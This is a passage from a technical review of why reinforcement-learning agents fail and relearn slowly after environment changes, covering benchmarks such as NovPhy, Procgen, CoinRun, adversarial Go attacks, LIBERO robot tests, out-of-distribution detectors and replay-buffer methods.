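Gamage and colleagues show pass rates before the change only as curves, so the exact size of each drop is unavailable. They report that some agents that performed well before a change did much worse after it. The row for the new colour gives a rough idea of the scale, since a new colour hardly affects how to aim. The frozen DQN passed 65% of those levels, but only 6% of the levels with a fan.

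Continued learning added four points to the frozen network's average, presumably because 40 levels give ordinary reinforcement learning very little experience to learn from. NAPPING added far more, except when the solution required several forces. On those levels, the two agents that used NAPPING passed 11% and 16%, while people passed 87%. Both agents passed at least 36% of levels in every other situation.

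The zeros for the moved slingshot and inverted gravity come from the trajectory planner that the agents used to aim. The planner came with the testbed and assumes normal conditions, so the agents' aim stayed wrong however much they learned about targets. With gravity inverted, the random agent did best of the eleven, at 3%, probably because it picks its release points without the planner. Excluding these two changes, the average gap between people and the DQN with NAPPING shrinks from 40 points to 22. Part of the human lead is therefore due to a planner that the agents could not revise.

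People also adapted much faster, passing 74% of all their altered levels, including the first. The DQN with NAPPING scored higher than people on magnetic blocks, but its score covers levels 21 to 40, while the human score covers the third and fourth levels. Gamage and colleagues note that the agent had not reached the human pass rate within the number of levels that people played.

But the changes were less new to the volunteers than to the agents. A 25-year-old volunteer has encountered fans, magnets and storms before, while the agents had trained only on ordinary levels of the same type. The volunteers also had reason to expect changes, because they had to say after every level whether they had noticed anything new. Their scores therefore reflect prior experience with physics as well as an ability to adapt. The scores do show that the altered levels were solvable, which many tests of novelty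 never establish.

These results date from 2023. *NovPhy* (Pinto, Gamage and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, again concludes that agents typically adapt more slowly than people. No one appears to have published scores for later agents. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models that process images and text on 34 Angry Birds levels, but these came from the original game, with no change of rules. *PACE-Bench* (2026) is closer in design to *NovPhy*. An agent starts with a working solution to a physics task and has 20 attempts to adapt it after an undisclosed change. In both benchmarks, the changed task is solvable but the old solution fails. The 40-point gap may therefore not hold for current models.

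### Strategies that cannot learn

Some deployed systems can't be updated quickly enough, or at all. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) measured how fixed strategies perform when the rules of a game change.

Kejriwal and colleagues' main test used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Thirty strategies played each other for 100 rounds per pair, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered sets. The game is not zero-sum, but they scored it as if it were by comparing the two players, so that their scores add up to 1. In the other test, ten strategies for two-player Texas Hold'em poker played 1,000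 hands per pair under each of five rule changes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the scores of 27 of the 30 strategies changed significantly at the 99% level, and those of one more did at the 95% level. The other two, Appeaser and AdapTitForTat, showed no significant change. Always cooperating and always defecting varied the most, with average scores between about 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the payoffs. Tit-for-Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, stayed within a narrow range, as did its variants.

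The effect of a change depended on whether it altered the incentives. Multiplying every payoff by 100 made no difference. When the exploited cooperator got the largest payoff and the exploiter the next largest, cooperation became the better choice in every case, and strategies that often cooperated ranked higher.

In poker the effects were smaller. Kejriwal and colleagues measure the impact of a change as the average shift in score across all pairings. Swapping the players' hands before the showdown had the largest impact, about 0.09, which means that on average nine percentage points of the money in a pairing ended up with a different player. Limiting players to going all-in or folding after the first shared cards came next, at about 0.07. Reordering the ranks of hands or cards and removing all cards below ten had less effect. Strategies that always called or always raised varied most. The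 strategy that acted at random had the highest average score after the changes.

The survivors' scores are limited evidence that they adapted well. The two scores in a pairing always add up to 1, so the average cannot fall. In one altered Prisoner's Dilemma, both players always received equal payoffs, so every strategy scored 0.5, even though a pair could earn 60 points each or 20,000 each depending on their moves. This scoring also favors Tit-for-Tat. It copies its opponent, so it can be exploited at most one more time than it exploits, which tends to keep the two scores close whatever the payoffs.

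Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that the random poker player is robust because rule changes can hardly disrupt a strategy with no pattern. A simpler explanation is that the player was already winning. Before any change, it took about three-quarters of the money from one of the two most elaborate strategies. Most of the other strategies fold after the first shared cards whenever an opponent goes all-in, which a random player sometimes does. The study's robustness score is the average result after a change, without subtracting the result before it, so a strategy that starts high ranks as robust.

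### From small games to a military simulator

Separate studies use different tasks and agents, so it is hard to judge from them whether results carry over to larger settings. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. Chao and colleagues adapted HYDRA, a planning agent previously used in Angry Birds, Minecraft and CartPole, to a simulated air strike. HYDRA compares the predicted outcome with the actual one and revises its model of the world when the two differ too much. They ran it in a medium-fidelity simulator and in a high-fidelity one with more randomness, hidden information and continuous time. The baseline plans missions but cannot revise its model.

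| Change | HYDRA, medium fidelity | HYDRA, high fidelity | Baseline, high fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles reach farther | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| The target is harder to destroy | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Severe weather on the route | 85% | 71% | 0% |

These are the shares of battles after the change in which the aircraft destroyed the target. The baseline destroyed the target in every battle before the change and in none after it. HYDRA did better than the baseline in both simulators, but with longer-range missiles it destroyed the target in every battle in the simpler, medium-fidelity simulator and in only 9% of battles in the more realistic one. HYDRA's planning model was less complete in the realistic simulator, where it destroyed the target in only 78% of battles even before the change. That accounts for some of the difference, but the gap between the simulators grew from 22 percentage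 points before the change to 91 after it, so the realistic setting seems to have made adaptation itself harder. The shares also leave out aircraft losses, and only half of HYDRA's aircraft survived the longer-range missiles in the medium-fidelity simulator.

HYDRA also had an advantage that it would lack against a real novelty, because the quantities it can revise match the changes in the table almost exactly. It can revise only quantities that its engineers chose in advance, including missile range, the durability of enemy targets and the location of bad weather. For a kind of change the engineers did not foresee, it might have no corresponding quantity to revise.

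NovPhy also simplified the task by having its learning agents train and play on levels from the same templates, because Gamage and colleagues knew that such agents generalise poorly to other templates. For agents like these, recovery rates measured in small games therefore probably overestimate recovery in larger settings. The finding that agents that can revise their behaviour do better than agents that can't seems more likely to hold there.

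### The organisers' lessons against the figures

NovPhy supports the finding by Holder and colleagues that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection. Its evaluators told the learning agents when the change came, but the DQN that kept learning still averaged only 19%. In the high-fidelity military simulator, HYDRA detected the longer-range missiles in every trial but destroyed only 9% of the targets. Goel's planner reported the axe every time but gained almost nothing from it.

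Detection matters for some agents, though. HYDRA starts its repairs only after it detects a discrepancy, so it would keep its old plan if it missed one. In a few NovPhy combinations, people who took longer to notice the change did worse afterwards. But with the stronger updraft and a single force, people adapted equally well whether or not they noticed the change.

False alarms can also coincide with losses. In the high-fidelity simulator, HYDRA's false-alarm rate was 22% in the trials with longer-range missiles and 17% in those with a harder target. It failed at the same rates before the change. The most likely reason is that HYDRA misclassified ordinary bad luck as a change in the world.

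One of Chao's results fits the organisers' finding that characterising a change did little to help adaptation. When advanced enemy jets appeared, HYDRA sometimes wrongly inferred that the missiles had gained range. It then sent its aircraft on a wider route, which happened to avoid the jets, and it destroyed every target in the medium-fidelity simulator. However, HYDRA did recover by revising its model, and a revision that did not affect the route would not have helped.

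Some agents that could not adapt lost no performance under SAIL-ON's changes, but the frozen networks in NovPhy show how narrow such robustness can be. The frozen DQN did as well with a new colour as the version that kept learning (65% and 66%), and no worse in the storm. But its pass rate was 10% or less in each of the other six changes, so testing it only on colours would have made it look robust.

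The last lesson is that interactive tasks differ fundamentally from perceptual ones, such as recognising images. An agent that acts can try things and see what happens, whereas an image classifier needs someone to label unfamiliar pictures correctly. Naive Adapt is essentially Pig Shooter with a search added after the change, and the search raised the average from 1% to 18%. People took slightly longer to notice changes they could discover only by shooting, such as magnetic blocks, than changes they could see at once. These experiments include no perceptual task, so they cannot confirm the contrast. They do suggest that being able to explore is of limited use to an agent that doesn't explore, such as the planner that didn't pick up the axe.

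## Why does a well-trained policy fail when the environment changes?

Training rewards a policy only for what it does in the training environments. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average return over the training environments when π chooses the actions

and J has no term for any other environment. Policies that tie on J can therefore behave very differently elsewhere.

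Two agents learn DoorKey in an environment where the yellow key opens the door. Agent A fetches the yellow key and toggles the door until it opens. Agent B does the same, but if the door is still shut after one attempt, it drops the yellow key and fetches the blue one. The door always opens on the first attempt in training, so both agents earn the same return. When the keys are swapped so that the blue one opens the door instead, A scores zero, while B reaches the goal after a detour.

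Training is also more likely to produce A than B. A failed toggle leaves the grid unchanged, so B can act differently the second time only because it remembers the failure. In any MDP, some policy with no memory and no randomness achieves the highest possible return, and standard algorithms converge towards such a policy. If that policy has learned to toggle in that state, it will keep toggling until the episode runs out of steps.

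### Hidden uncertainty in a fully visible task

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a well-trained policy can fail even when the rules stay the same and the agent is only playing a new level of a familiar game. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which is always right if the robot reads it correctly. The robot can memorize the maps of the training zoos, so in training it earns more reward by following the map than by spending time looking through windows. In a new zoo, the map is the worse choice unless the robot can correctly read more than 95% of unfamiliar maps.

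The map shows everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed, but the robot has seen too few maps to be certain how to interpret this one. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden part of the environment. The training experience D is compatible with many MDPs, and Bayes' rule gives each MDP M a probability P(M | D). Each episode takes place in a single MDP drawn at random from this distribution, and the agent sees the states but isn't told which MDP it is in. A task with a hidden component is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and they call this one the epistemic POMDP because the hidden component represents the agent's own lack of knowledge. They prove that if the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

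An agent in a new environment doesn't know which MDP it is in, so its best policy is the best policy for a POMDP. That policy usually needs memory, so that it can use each failure as evidence about which MDP it faces.

It is easy to calculate how much an agent loses by ignoring that evidence when it faces a door with three keys. Suppose a symbol on the wall shows which key fits, and the agent has learned all the symbols in its training grids. In a new grid it sees an unfamiliar symbol, and its experience supports probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three keys. The agent loses one point for each failed attempt, and the episode ends after 20 failures.

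| What the agent does in the new grid | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|
| Tries the likeliest key every time | 8.0 |
| Picks a key at random every time | 2.0 |
| Picks at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | 1.7 |
| Tries the likeliest key, then the second, then the third | 0.5 |

The first policy picks the right key on the first try in 60% of grids and fails 20 times in each of the other 40%, for an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 failures per grid. It is optimal in every training grid, where the agent knows the right key for certain, but here it averages four times as many failures as picking at random. The third is the best policy without memory, according to a formula that Ghosh and colleagues derive, and the fourth is the best of all policies.

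In one experiment, a DQN learned to label 10,000 images of clothing, losing a point for each wrong guess and guessing again until it was right or had used 20 guesses. On new images, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label to the end. A version that guessed at random after a first mistake did better, and so did one that worked by elimination, although all three performed equally well in training.

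A policy can also do badly on average even if it is optimal in nearly every world the agent considers possible. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of those worlds and loses 199 in the rest. Always taking it is optimal with 99% probability, but its expected return is −1 per step, while an agent that takes it half the time loses only 0.5 on average. The best action may not be optimal in any possible world. If flipping one switch earns 1 point in world X and loses 2 in world Y, and flipping a second switch does the reverse, an agent that considers both worlds equally likely should leave both switches alone. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding a standard amount of randomness to a policy can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

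The argument doesn't fully account for novelty because it assumes that the agent's prior covers the environment it ends up in. An agent that assigns no probability to a door changing its key has no reason to hedge against that change, so the Bayes-optimal policy would toggle the door with the yellow key like any other policy. The epistemic POMDP explains why agents fail in new environments of a kind they could have expected. When the environment is truly novel, agents face the same difficulty, and their prior also excludes the actual environment.

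### What games have shown

Procgen is a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones from the same generator, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

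Ghosh and colleagues tested their method, LEEP, on four of the games in which the gap was large, with 200 training levels each. LEEP trains four policies on different random samples of the levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. Where the samples lead to different behaviour, the combined policy spreads its probability over several actions. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell as training continued and ended below that of the untrained policy. The results fit the theory, but LEEP's policies have no memory, so the experiments test hedging but not information gathering.

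In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues described a different kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, agents still jumped over the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

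Adding more levels of the same kind could not have fixed this, because both goals lead to the same behavior in all of them. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels made the failure much less common. But the designers knew to vary the coin's position only because they knew which two features had been confused.

Even superhuman Go programs can have such gaps. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. A human expert could also learn the method and win with it.

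In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, from 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the attack. In the first, KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo through nine rounds against ever newer attackers. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variants of the same ring.

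The rules of Go did not change in these experiments. The attackers steered the game into positions that self-play had hardly ever produced and that KataGo evaluated wrongly. Because they searched for the worst case, the result is weak evidence about how often an ordinary change would cause a failure. It is stronger evidence about the limits of patching, since training against one version of a weakness left similar versions exploitable, even with fixed rules and a perfect simulator.

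### Robot arms that reach for where the object used to be

The clearest recent evidence comes from vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Researchers usually compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Many models score above 90%, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start.

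Moving the objects or altering the task cut the success rates of three robot models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, from over 90% to nearly zero. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after the objects were moved. When the bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, a model still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also fetched the salad dressing when its instruction was replaced with a string of random letters.

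This is the same problem as in CoinRun. A policy that reaches for the bottle and one that reaches for the place where the bottle stands have the same success rate as long as the bottle never moves.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) separated the changes into seven types and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in percent for four models and four of these types.

| Model | Standard test | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Objects moved or added | New background |
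|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 77 | 92 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 70 | 79 |
| π0-FAST | 86 | 66 | 25 | 70 | 68 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 34 | 80 |

The standard scores of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 differ by three points, but the gap grows to 44 points when the main camera is moved. Part of the reason is that OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which this change doesn't affect. A version without the wrist camera scored only 17% when the main camera was moved.

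A policy's score can hold steady after one change because of the same shortcut that makes it fail after another. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions given to OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate fell by only 16 points, largely because the model was ignoring the instructions. Deleting the instruction altogether hardly changed the success rate in one of the four groups of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

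Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus. In 2025, OpenVLA-OFT averaged about 73% over the seven types of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 80.03% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training, and *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5% under the same condition. The *RoboSeed* model scores 96.75% on LIBERO itself, so the gap between the standard and altered tests has shrunk from roughly 24 points to 17. Some visual changes now lower scores only slightly. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), NEO-VLA fell only from 76% to 69% in randomised scenes on another benchmark, although on LIBERO-Plus its advantage was smaller for changes to the robot or the layout.

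LIBERO-Plus is also an easier test than LIBERO-PRO. *APT* (2026) notes that none of the changes in LIBERO-Plus alters what the robot has to do, whereas LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects and changes which ones the robot must handle. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that π0 averages 36.0% on LIBERO-PRO, and 40.5% with the paper's proposed improvement.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) comes closest to a test of novelty, because 20 of its 42 types of change, such as an object moving or the camera failing, happen while the robot is already acting. It tests 17 models on eight tasks. The models score between 64% and 98.5% on the standard tasks. Changes during the task reduce success by 26.5 points on average, and changes made before the start reduce it by 25 to 42 points, depending on the model. FastWAM beats π0.5 on the standard tasks (97.8% vs. 93.3%) but loses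 to it when changes occur during the task (70.1% vs. 73.8%).

Robustness to one set of changes doesn't carry over well to another. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data averaged 59.2% under the changes made before the start, and a comparable version trained without that data averaged 59.3%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to rote memorisation, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from an overlapping team, argues that grasping at absent objects does not by itself establish memorisation. It reports a more direct experiment comparing a robot that keeps receiving new camera images with one that sees only the last image before the change. When nothing changes, new images raise OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 51 percentage points. When the target object moves, they raise it from 0% to only 5.4%, so the model can hardly use the new position shown in the images. This is consistent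 with memorised positions, but a model that locates objects correctly and never learned to correct a movement partway through would produce the same results.

Five models in the benchmark each handled two particular changes well separately, with success rates between 70% and 99%, but all five fell to between 9% and 13% when both changes occurred together. The combination may expose a weakness that all five share. It may also have made most of the benchmark's eight tasks close to impossible, since a model that could solve only one of the eight would have a similar success rate.

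### Why the policy doesn't register the change

None of these policies can signal that a situation is unfamiliar. A policy network turns any input of the right size into an action, and the training objective J doesn't reward it for recognising inputs it hasn't seen. Its confidence isn't a reliable sign of familiarity either, since neural classifiers can be highly confident about inputs unlike their training data.

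Engineers can add a separate detector that learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) explains that this is harder for an agent than for an image classifier, because the agent's own actions help determine what it sees next. Each input may also look normal on its own even though the relationship between inputs has changed, as with the swapped keys in DoorKey.

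Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a DQN trained to land a simulated spacecraft. They trained the detectors on 30 normal flights, then used them to score flights that each had one of nine faults. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment after the fault began than to a random moment from a normal flight. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the highest AUROC any detector achieved on each of six faults.

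| Fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings jump to a new range | 0.997 |
| Every movement is larger than it should be | 0.927 |
| Movements become gradually larger | 0.869 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 0.697 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Noise is easy to detect because the readings look wrong. Late readings all look plausible because each was correct a moment earlier. The last fault is the most similar to the swapped keys because it changes the result of a single action. Its low score is partly due to the scoring method, which counts every moment after the fault begins as abnormal, even when the main engine is off and the spacecraft moves normally. Even a detector that caught every altered movement would therefore lose points. A shut door in DoorKey is also a much clearer contradiction than a slightly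 larger movement of the spacecraft.

A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) was the best detector on average, at 0.874. Its several networks predict the next state from the current state and action, and its anomaly score rises when even the closest prediction is wrong. Because it predicts the result of each action, this kind of detector could catch the swapped keys, which a detector that uses only states would miss.

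PEDM has its own weakness in detecting errors that are correlated over time. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier tests mostly used noise that was independent from one moment to the next or a constant change such as different gravity. Dirt on a camera lens, however, causes the same error again and again. The researchers trained agents with independent noise, then partway through an episode made each error depend on earlier ones without making the errors larger. PEDM was close to guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself.

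Their own detector, DEXTER, looks for statistical patterns over the last ten steps. It did best in 28 of those 30 comparisons, though it reached only 0.51 to 0.70 on a simulated robot arm with noise in the environment. PEDM did better than DEXTER under severe changes to the physics of CartPole. When the agent's actions had a much stronger or weaker effect than usual, PEDM detected the change after 1.7 steps on average and DEXTER after 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors, so that a short window catches sudden breaks and a long one catches slow patterns.

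*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) sets its alarm threshold with a statistical method that guarantees a minimum rate of correct detections. This guarantee can rest only on data the designers have, which can't include data from a change no one foresaw.

A detector's alarm can stop the machine or hand control to a person or a simpler, safer program, but the agent still has to learn how to act in the changed environment.

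## Why is relearning after a change slow?

An agent that keeps learning after a change starts with value estimates and stored data that describe the old environment, and it usually explores less by the end of training. New learning can also overwrite skills the agent still needs (catastrophic forgetting), and long training can leave a neural network less able to learn (loss of plasticity).

### Values that are out of date

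Q-learning, the method behind DQN, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and the last term is the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′.

Suppose that when the keys are swapped, an agent values using the yellow key at 0.9 and using the blue key at 0.3. The yellow key now earns no reward, so the target in square brackets is 0. With α = 0.1, each failure multiplies the estimate by 0.9. The estimate is still 0.31 after ten failures and drops to 0.28 after the eleventh, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action fails 11 times before it tries the blue key. A learning rate of 0.5 would reduce this to two failures, but the agent would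 then overreact to bad luck wherever outcomes are partly random.

Relearning can take much longer if a failure doesn't end the attempt. When a toggle fails in DoorKey, the agent stays in the same state, where toggling still has an estimated value of 0.9, so the target is γ × 0.9 instead of 0. With γ = 0.99, each failure lowers the estimate by only 0.1%, and the agent needs 1,099 failures.

These counts are for a single state, and other states keep their old values until the agent revisits them. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, propose making such values fade. Alongside the ordinary updates, their method picks states at random and pulls the values of all their actions towards a baseline b:

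Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + ηb

An estimate that is never updated from experience therefore drifts to b. Adding this method to DQN and to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy along with the values, raised returns in all six test environments, where the physics drifted or the rewards flipped. It also did better than periodically resetting the network. But PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, had the highest average return in three of the six. The method also has to generate realistic states, which is hard when a state is a camera image.

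### Exploration that has faded

An agent keeps taking actions it overrates and so collects the evidence against them, but it avoids actions it underrates and learns nothing more about them. For example, if deadly lava becomes safe, the estimated value of stepping on it stays low until the agent steps on it by chance.

A DQN takes a random action with probability ε, which designers usually lower from nearly 100% to a few percent during training. This makes sense in a fixed environment, where the agent has less and less to discover. But ε is already low by the time the environment changes, so the agent rarely acts randomly. Störck and colleagues think this is probably why the plain DQN failed to adapt in their tests.

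Suppose a new shortcut requires three specific actions in a row that the trained policy would never choose. If the agent has seven actions and explores 5% of the time, the chance of taking each one is 0.05 ÷ 7, or 1 in 140, and the chance of taking all three is about 1 in 2.7 million per attempt. At the start of training, when every action was random, the chance of taking all three would have been 1 in 343. The old route still yields the same reward as before, so nothing prompts the agent to search.

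### Eleven exploration algorithms

Balloch compared eleven exploration methods on five changes, four of them in grid worlds. In the fifth, a simulated two-legged walker's thighs grew from 0.15 to 0.30 metres. The keys swapped after 5 million steps, and the lava became safe and the thighs grew after 10 million. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports that the changes came after 1 to 20 million steps, long enough for most runs to converge on the original task.

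The table shows how many steps, in millions, the agents took to recover from the four changes that made the old behaviour fail or do worse. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards an agent for reaching situations where it poorly predicts the effects of its own actions.

| Change | Fastest method | Plain PPO | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other key opens the door (delta) | NoisyNets, 0.97 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
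| Safe lava becomes deadly (barrier) | RE3, 0.90 | 2.56 | 7.58 |
| Walls become deadly lava (barrier) | RE3, 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| The walker's thighs lengthen (delta) | DIAYN, 1.66 | 3.40 | 4.18 |

DIAYN, which trains one policy to behave in several distinct ways, barely beat NoisyNets on the walker (1.66 million steps against 1.69 million). Balloch concludes that randomness and deliberate variety help adaptation most. But the differences between methods are often small compared with the differences between runs. When the walls became lava, the standard deviation was 0.21 million steps for RE3 and 0.32 million for plain PPO. The averages also exclude runs that never recovered, which makes RE3 in particular look better than it was on the deadly lava.

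NoisyNets adapted fastest to the swapped keys but failed to find the shortcut that opened when deadly lava became safe. ICM, NGU and GIRL did not find it consistently, and DIAYN did best. The noise in NoisyNets' weights mostly produces behaviour close to the old policy, which may be enough to adjust a walking gait but not to cross lava that the agent has learned to avoid.

Balloch attributes ICM's poor results to its focus on the agent's own actions, since a novelty comes from outside the agent. This explanation doesn't fit the swapped keys very well, because the agent discovers that change by toggling the door, so its own action produces the surprise.

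In the grid worlds, methods that learned the original task quickly tended to adapt slowly. *Is Exploration All You Need?* suggests that their networks had overfitted to the original task, making the trained weights a bad starting point for the next one. On the walker, methods that learned quickly also tended to adapt quickly, perhaps because much of what an agent learns about moving its legs still applies when they get longer.

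The experimenters also switched off the gradual reduction of exploration that some of these methods normally use. The comparison therefore shows what exploration can do if it is still active when the change comes, and it often isn't in ordinary training.

### Choosing which experience to learn from

Even if the agent explores, its old experience can slow its learning. DQN and many other agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If a buffer holds a million transitions and the agent has taken 10,000 steps since the change, on average 99% of each sample comes from the old environment. If the buffer is full of successes with the yellow key, training on them will keep pushing that key's estimated value back up. With 99% old data, the estimate in the first example would settle at about 0.89. It would fall below 0.3 only once more than two-thirds of the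 sampled attempts with that key came from after the change.

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from the data in the buffer, then train their policy on sequences of states that the model generates. Balloch explains that old data are normally harmless to Dreamer, because how the environment works doesn't depend on which policy collected the data. But after the environment changes, the old data describe rules that no longer apply.

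*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) gives Dreamer a preference for experience that it has rarely trained on or that its world model predicts badly. Each transition gets the priority

cβ^ν + (|L| + ε)^a

where ν is how often the agent has trained on the transition and L is the model's latest error on it. The other symbols are constants, with β below 1, so the first term shrinks each time the agent uses the transition.

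Balloch built Dual Objective Priority Sampling (DOPS) on this method. The world model has to predict the whole environment, while the policy needs to earn reward, so the same data may not suit both. DOPS chooses 80% of the world model's data by the priority above and 20% at random. Dreamer then imagines a sequence of future states from each sampled state. Its policy consists of a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. DOPS ranks the imagined sequences by temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's estimate for one state and the reward plus its estimate for the next. The critic trains on the two-thirds with the largest errors because it has most to learn there. The actor trains on the two-thirds with the smallest errors because a mistaken critic would push it towards bad actions.

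In Balloch's test, the walker's thighs changed from 0.175 to 0.30 metres or the reverse, and the agents had 100,000 steps to adapt. After the thighs shortened, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary Dreamer but no faster than Curious Replay, though its results varied less over the five runs. DOPS had a clearer advantage in learning the original task, where Curious Replay needed about twice as many steps to reach the same reward. The faster adaptation therefore seems to come mainly from prioritising new and poorly predicted data, as Curious Replay does, while the separate data for actor and critic may make it steadier. Balloch also lists tests on swapped keys and a heavier four-legged robot, but presents results only for the walker.

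The simplest remedy for stale data is to discard them. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with DreamerV3 on a similar walker. One version sampled from the whole buffer of up to a million transitions, another sampled only the newest 10,000, and a third kept a varied selection of past experience. The table shows the average return over the 90,000 frames after the change.

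| Change | Whole buffer | Newest 10,000 | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors drop to half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor fails | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength keeps alternating | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data nearly doubled the return after a permanent change, but cut it by 40% when the old conditions kept coming back and by 21% when nothing changed. It began to help when the loss of motor strength reached somewhere between 40% and 50%. The varied selection did best after all three changes, but its lead over the whole buffer was well within the margin of error when strength alternated.

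Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple estimation problem. An agent wants to know one quantity, such as the strength of a motor. It has n₀ old measurements and n₁ new ones, each with noise of variance σ², and the true value has shifted by M. The best weight to give the old data is

β* = (σ²/n₁) ÷ (M² + σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁)

With 1,000 old measurements, 10 new ones and a noise variance of 1, the old data should get 99% of the weight if nothing has changed, 52% after a shift of 0.3, and 9% after a shift of 1. A sensible agent may adapt slowly to a small change because its old data still give a better estimate than the few new measurements. Choosing the right weight is difficult because the agent doesn't know the size of the shift.

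A low prediction error doesn't reliably indicate which data to keep. Yang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to transitions that the world model predicted badly, assuming these were out of date. The returns were about the same as with the whole buffer (163 and 246 after the permanent changes). This may be partly because a model trained in the old environment at first predicts the old data well and the new data badly, so the rule gives less weight to the new data the agent needs. Curious Replay instead gives more weight to transitions that the model predicts badly.

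### Forgetting what still works

Old data also protect a network from catastrophic forgetting. A learner can update one entry in a table of values without changing the rest, but a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. Training adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the current data, and nothing preserves the network's outputs for situations missing from those data.

Suppose a linear model estimates the value of a state as the dot product of a weight vector w and the state's feature vector φ, which has length 1. An update that changes the value of state s changes the value of another state s′ by φ(s) · φ(s′) times as much. In the first example, 11 failures lower the value of using the yellow key by 0.62. If the feature vectors for using the key and walking through an open door have a dot product of 0.8, the value of walking through the door falls by 0.49. The agent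 then has to relearn that value, although that part of the task hasn't changed.

Recovery is slow because the agent loses skills it still needs in the new environment, such as finding a key, carrying it and reaching the goal.

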